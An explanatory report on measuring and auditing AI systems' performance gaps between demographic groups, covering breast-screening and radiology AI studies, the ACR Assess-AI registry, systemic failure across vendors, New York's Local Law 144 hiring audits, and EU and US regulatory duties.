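The clearest gap in the Google study was between scanner models. The AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model for further tests, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on an older Hologic model. Cancer is too rare to account for most of that difference, so many of the extra recalls were probably false alarms. A service with only one kind of scanner couldn't have made this comparison. But the two models may have been used on different populations of women, so the scanner may not be the cause.

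The researchers then ran the AI in the background at 12 London screening sites, using a threshold based on the older data. In the first two weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Since gaps between groups can change with the threshold, the earlier results for each group may not hold at the new one. The live test included only 73 cancers, too few to check this.

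*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a commercial system on 306,839 screenings from three British centres. Several of the authors worked for the system's developer. In the main simulation, the AI replaced the second human reader only when it agreed with the first, and a second human read the remaining cases. The results therefore describe the combined performance of the AI and human readers, who could correct some of the AI's errors.

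| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | Two human readers | AI as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Non-white women | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The AI left the difference between the groups almost unchanged. The number of cancers found also depends on how many women in each group have cancer, so the difference isn't evidence that screening misses more cancers in non-white women.

Combining the three centres added no ethnicity data, since only the London centre supplied it. Even there, ethnicity was missing for 17% of screenings, and the main comparison merged Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity women into one group. A weakness that affected only Black women, who made up about 30% of the merged group, would have been hard to see. Adding hospitals increases the data on a group only if those hospitals treat its members and record that they belong to it.

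### A national registry for radiology AI

These studies each covered a limited period. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI that monitors AI products continuously while hospitals use them. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, participating sites submit four kinds of data:

- technical details of each scan, such as the equipment and protocol
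- the AI's result
- the patient's demographic details
- the text of the radiologist's report

Software at each site helps remove identifying information, and the date of the scan is the only protected health information the registry requires. A commercial language model then reads each report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull. The registry compares the answer with the AI's result and tells the site how often the two agree.

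Sites can also compare their results with national benchmarks and with those of similar facilities, according to ACR's description of the service, *Assess-AI*. The registry matches facilities by region, type, trauma level and whether they are urban or rural. These comparisons give a hospital information it couldn't get from its own records. If an AI product agrees with radiologists on 85% of scans at one hospital but 93% at similar hospitals, the first hospital has a good reason to check its scanners and settings.

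ACR's descriptions of the registry include no results for separate patient groups and no mention of benchmarks by age, sex or race. The registry already collects demographic details, so it could calculate such figures. For now, a hospital with an ordinary overall agreement rate couldn't tell from these benchmarks whether the product works badly for one group.

### Why agreement with a report isn't accuracy

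ACR calls the findings that the language model extracts a "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked them. They can be wrong if the radiologist missed something, if the report is unclear or if the language model misreads it.

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, examined this approach using 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, all of which a commercial product had checked for bleeding. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones that seemed to conflict with the product's result, and judged 14% of them too ambiguous or incomplete to determine whether there was a bleed. Some language models also misclassified bleeding in the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

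The product's measured performance depended on which language models read the reports. Flanders and colleagues measured the product's agreement with the reports on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when nine models voted, although the product's own results were the same. If one hospital's reports are harder for the language model to read, the product will seem to perform worse there. This could create a false gap between groups that mostly attend different hospitals.

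The radiologists in that study had also seen the product's output before writing their reports. If they relied on it, they may have repeated some of its mistakes, and these would count as agreement.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the AI finds | 90 | 70 |
| Bleeds in the radiologists' reports, including all those the AI finds | 97 | 75 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 93% | 93% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |

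The 20-point gap does not appear in the reports because the radiologists also miss more bleeds in group B. An auditor could ask other radiologists to read a random sample of scans from each group without seeing the AI's result, or check later records for bleeds that everyone missed at first.

### People whom every system fails

The studies so far mostly test one system at a time. Someone failed by one system may be able to use another, unless every available system fails them. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call this last case systemic failure in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. In their example, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten good job candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If no candidate is rejected more than once, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20%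 in both cases, so auditing each company separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

Toups and colleagues measured systemic failure in eleven datasets of faces, speech and text. Each dataset had results from three commercial systems, made by companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. If the systems' errors were unrelated, the share of cases that all three got wrong would be the product of their error rates. The table compares that expected share with the actual share for four of the datasets.

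| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if errors were unrelated | All three actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Sentiment in text (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

In all eleven datasets, systemic failure was more common than it would be if the systems' errors were unrelated. On WAIMAI, more than half of the best system's mistakes were on texts that the other two also got wrong, so switching systems would usually not have helped.

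Improvements to individual systems did little to reduce systemic failures, the cases that every system gets wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on WAIMAI. It got 78 texts right that all three systems had previously got wrong, but it also made new mistakes on 78 texts that the other two already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures didn't fall. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that every other system got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of the improvement.

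Some overlap is unavoidable because some cases are hard for any system. In one set of faces, systemic failure was more common on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about. But all three systems also failed on some faces that almost every labeller agreed about. The systems may share training data or design choices, but Toups and colleagues couldn't check this because the companies disclose so little. The datasets consist of single photographs, recordings and texts, so they don't show that the systems fail any one person every time.

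The evidence about groups of people comes from 656 photographs of skin lesions, which biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. Two AI models were both wrong about the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than if their errors were unrelated, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. Two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models', but by similar amounts for every skin tone. If the three skin-tone groups were about the same size, the 8.2 points represent only about 18 photographs, so this is an early sign of a problem rather than a reliable estimate of its size.

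*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems for breast screening, and all of them performed significantly better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. A clinic that switched from one of these systems to another might still have a gap between younger and older women. The study doesn't show whether the systems missed cancers in the same women, which matters if a clinic hopes to use a second system to catch the first one's mistakes.

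To find out whether different systems fail the same people, an auditor needs several systems' results for the same people. Hospitals that use different products could run each product on a shared set of stored scans with confirmed diagnoses, then count the cases in each group that all the products missed. Pooling records from fifty hospitals that use the same product wouldn't be enough, because those records include only that product's results.

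## New York's pooled hiring audits and the duties set by other laws

Hospitals took part in most of those studies by choice. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 instead requires employers to have their hiring software audited every year, and the city lets them use pooled data for the audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States. Enforcement began in July 2023.

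*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) explains the law's terms. The law covers software that scores or screens applicants for a job or promotion, if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The tool's vendor has no duties under the law, though it may arrange an audit for its customers.

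For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share that scored above the median of the whole sample. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio.

The ratio matters because US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls it a rule of thumb, and it isn't the legal test for discrimination. The rule has also become less important federally since April 2025, when a presidential order told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal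 outcomes alone. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

The audits measure selection rather than accuracy, so they can't show whether the tool rejects more good candidates in one group than in another. For example, a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in this audit, even though it would be useless to the employer.

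### Who may rely on other employers' data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. Under *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* of the Rules of the City of New York, these records may come from several employers. But an employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. In the rule's example, an employment agency has six months of data, too little for an audit of its own. It can rely on an audit of other organisations' data if it provides its own records "for use and consideration".

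This is a sensible way to get employers to contribute. A small employer can learn much more from pooled records than from its own, but if employers could use the pool without adding their own data, many would contribute nothing and the pool would shrink.

Other parts of the rules make the audits weaker. The employers in a pool needn't hire for similar jobs. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use invented or specially collected test data, but the city hasn't defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for test data. Auditors may not infer race from names or addresses, and the city's guidance lets employers that don't collect demographic details use test data. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its real decisions by never asking applicants their race.

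An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Pooling data from more employers increases the group's numbers but not necessarily its share. The auditor could omit a group that made up 1.5% of a million applicants, even though its 15,000 members would be more than enough for a precise estimate.

### What 116 audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, some of which sold the tools.

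Over 98% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track applicants, but only about 2% had published an audit. This doesn't prove that most were breaking the law, because not all such software falls under it and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Employers that had published an audit often didn't seem to repeat it. The researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

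| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports that used historical data | 75% |
| Reports that used test data | 16% |
| Reports that didn't make clear which they used | 9% |
| Audits that lacked race or sex for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits that didn't identify the job | 62% |
| Audits that didn't give the date the employer first used the tool | 86% |

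An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the law compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Such ratios appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For example, some left out very small groups.

Each audit contains many ratios, so the 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues discuss, examined 386 ratios from 13 reports and found that 96% were above 0.8. At that rate, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. Some low ratios are due to chance. A tool that selects half of every group on average will still select fewer than 16 people from a group of 40 about 8% of the time, which gives a ratio below 0.8 against a comparison rate of 50%.

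None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. In the other 59%, both the disadvantaged group and the comparison group varied. An employer with a low ratio for a large group has good reason to investigate, but the audits rarely give outsiders enough detail to do so themselves.

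One audit's test data used applicant scores generated by a random number function, and another's produced identical selection rates for every group. Random scores will give ratios near 1 for any tool if the groups are large enough, so an audit that uses them provides no information about the software.

Even with real records, comparing groups at the median can miss a gap at the threshold an employer uses. If two equally large groups each have half their members scoring above the median, an employer that interviews only the top 10% of applicants might still interview 15% of one group and 5% of the other. The published ratio would be 1.0, while the ratio of interview rates would be 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting the disparity across the whole range of scores.

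### How missing records could change the verdict

In several audits, far more applicants lacked demographic details than had them. Where an audit gave the number of applicants without these details, Gerchick and colleagues applied the bounds described earlier for people with no recorded group. They assumed that all of these applicants belonged to one group, repeated this for each group, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8.

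They acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8. Both figures show how often the published data are too incomplete to tell whether a tool breaks the four-fifths rule, not how many tools break it. For Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants, who were often few or absent in the data, even a little missing information meant the true ratio could be almost anything.

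Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report the selection rate for applicants of unknown race or sex, which could narrow this range.

Some auditors and sellers drew firm conclusions anyway. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm said a tool had failed.

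### The same results under different employers' names

Some audits posted by different employers contained many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because the reports didn't mention that they shared results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools made by HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, and these audits probably drew on the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits with duplicates, and all but one concerned HireVue tools.

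Employers that contribute to one pooled audit should all publish the same result, so the duplicates don't show that anyone broke the rules. But a reader often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data the audit included, if any. An applicant rejected by one of these companies could learn something about the tool's record across its customers, but not about how that company used it.

This can conceal a lot. In a hypothetical case, ten employers use the same tool, and each has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The tenth employer sets a much higher passing score than the others.

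| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine employers | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Tenth employer | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| All ten together | 4,900 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.96 |

All ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.96. The tenth has a strong reason to prefer the pooled audit to one of its own, while an employer with a good record loses little either way. So pooling may appeal most to the employers whose practices most need attention.

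Pooling can also create a low ratio even when no employer treats the groups differently, just as adding the counts created a gap in the two-hospital example. This is likely in hiring because the law lets auditors combine employers that fill different kinds of jobs.

Pooling is still the best way to find a pattern that comes from the tool itself. If every employer's ratio is about 0.7 but each has too few applicants to be sure, only the combined data can establish the pattern. An audit could keep that benefit without hiding individual employers' results by reporting how many employers contributed, how many applicants each supplied, and the lowest and highest ratios among the larger employers. It could leave out employers' names and give each employer its own result privately. Gerchick and colleagues ask for part of this, a detailed account of how auditors collected, combined and filtered the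 data and of the thresholds employers set.

### What the city and the auditors reply

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the city's enforcement agency, told the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said that the agency had received few complaints and preferred an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Few complaints are weak evidence that employers comply, since rejected applicants usually can't tell that a tool caused the rejection or that an audit is missing.

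Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues, whose work Gerchick and colleagues cite, said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law's vague terms would let careless or dishonest firms choose convenient data.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In the report, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicated audits. DCI sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

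The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and most never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies that published audits and found very little wrong. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers posted the results. The agency had rarely taken enforcement action and hadn't checked whether companies fixed the problems.

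The agency replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Its lack of evidence is therefore a poor basis for saying that non-compliance isn't widespread.

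Enforcement may become stricter. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the agency in early 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November advice to companies, identifies algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's early priorities and advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still use the median, omit small groups and combine data from different employers unless the city also changed the rules.

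### European duties to monitor and to report

The European Union's AI Act places continuing duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices, but it doesn't require a yearly audit like New York's. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and their instructions must describe, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

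After release, a deployer must monitor the system as the instructions describe and inform the developer where relevant. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the developer immediately. The developer must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can be reportable as well as injury.

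In principle, this solves part of the problem of the fifty hospitals, because the developer collects results from all of them. But the Act doesn't require hospitals to send results for each group, and a hospital that sees two true cases a year from a minority group will probably notice nothing worth reporting. Whether the developer can detect gaps between groups therefore depends largely on what it asks hospitals for in its monitoring plan.

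Few of these duties are binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Developers and deployers may use sensitive data to look for bias | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
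| Main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The regulation didn't postpone the part of the Act that requires developers to monitor their systems after release. However, this duty covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Other systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so many of the tools that employers use today could remain exempt for years. The Commission may also relax some requirements for regulated products where another law gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify which.

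### Permission to use sensitive data, but not to pass it on

European data protection law generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, without a specific legal ground. The original AI Act gave developers of high-risk systems such a ground when they needed the data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses that provision. The 2026 regulation has replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which deployers can also use, as can developers of systems that aren't high-risk.

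This closes a gap in the law. A bank that bought a scoring system, for example, may now be able to record some customers' ethnicity to test whether the system works badly for a minority. It must show that the test is strictly necessary and that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it once the bank has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article explicitly does not require deployers to run such a test.

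For a pooled audit, the most important condition is that the sensitive data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". A hospital relying on this article alone apparently couldn't send data on its patients' ethnicity to an outside auditor or another hospital. Diagnoses are sensitive too, so the restriction could also cover the reference labels. Sex and age aren't special categories of data, but ordinary privacy rules still apply to them.

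Hospitals might have another legal ground, such as patients' explicit consent or a research exemption. Without one, the methods that keep records at each site are legally necessary as well as a precaution, and the totals that hospitals share must not allow anyone to identify a patient.

The 2026 regulation also strengthens public bodies that could combine evidence. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, and the market regulator must request them from the developer or deployer where necessary. An equality body could use these documents to compare several employers, but only if the employers had recorded results by group. The European Union has also given its AI Office powers to demand access to certain systems, order companies to preserve data and appoint outside auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own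 general-purpose model, with exceptions including medical devices.

### American rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires hospitals to tell both the agency and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and to tell the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency. This system works for faults such as a pump that stops working, but it is much less likely to reveal a performance gap, because a report of one missed diagnosis looks the same whether the software misses 10% of a group's cases or 40%, and nobody reports the cases it got right.

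In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of AI devices report results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and plan how they will monitor performance after sale. Such guidance isn't binding. Much hospital software also falls outside the FDA's rules, because a 2016 law exempts some programs whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. In January 2026 the agency made its guidance on such programs more lenient.

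Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required companies that sell certified patient-record software to show customers information about the predictive tools they supply, including what they know about the tools' fairness and their performance in outside tests. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on companies. Without them, a hospital that wanted to know whether anyone had tested a sepsis model on its minority patients would depend more on what the seller chose to disclose.

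An anti-discrimination rule that took effect in May 2025 requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The focus on inputs is a weakness because this search would have missed the algorithm that ranked patients by cost, which didn't use race. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

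None of these rules requires a hospital to count a system's errors by group or to share the counts. The national radiology registry, which already collects results and demographic details from many sites, is voluntary.

### Shared flaw reports and public monitoring

Software companies have long accepted reports of security flaws from outsiders, often through a central body that warns everyone affected. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI, with a standard report form, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a shared centre to pass reports to every company whose product may have the same flaw. A useful report of a performance gap would give the software version, the threshold, the definition of the group, and the counts of correct and wrong results.

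Flaw reports can't measure a gap, however, because people report failures much more often than successes. Suppose a system finds 90% of cases in a group, and each of fifty hospitals has two such cases. About ten hospitals will see at least one missed case. If only those hospitals send reports, the reports will cover about 19 cases, roughly ten of them missed, and the system will appear to find fewer than half of the cases. Reports can suggest where to look for a gap, but measuring it requires counts from all fifty hospitals.

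A government could do that more easily than a researcher, because it can compel replies. In 2024 Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed that governments help connect three kinds of information: where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products and what harm follows. A regulator with the first kind would know which hospitals or employers to ask, and could sample them at random instead of relying on volunteers. The main risks are that a central collection would attract thieves and that people might distrust a government holding it, so the regulator should collect totals rather than individual records wherever it can.

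### Why deployers keep results to themselves

A hospital that discovers that its software misses more illness in one group creates evidence that patients could use against it in court. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 takes a similar risk. Not measuring leaves the harm in place and may look worse to a judge later, even if it feels safer. Under an American act of 2005, hospitals can already send patient safety reports to approved organisations, and courts generally can't force them to disclose those reports. Extending this protection to comparisons between groups would probably encourage hospitals to share them. It should cover only the analysis and not the underlying medical records, or it would help hospitals hide what happened to a patient.

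Contracts are another obstacle. A seller may treat test results as confidential or forbid customers from publishing comparisons, and a customer may not want rivals to learn whom it rejects or how often its doctors are wrong. Hospitals and employers have the most power to change this before they buy, when they can insist on the right to share results by group with an auditor and with the product's other users.

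Cost may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because an organisation can benefit from the work without paying for it. If fifty hospitals each spend staff time checking diagnoses and ethnicity records, they learn whether the model has a gap, but so do the developer and any hospital that did nothing. New York addresses this by requiring employers to contribute to the pool before they can rely on it, and buyers could do the same by making shared results a condition of using a common system. The developer could also pay for the work, since it earns money from every site, but an independent auditor should then choose the sites and hold the data.
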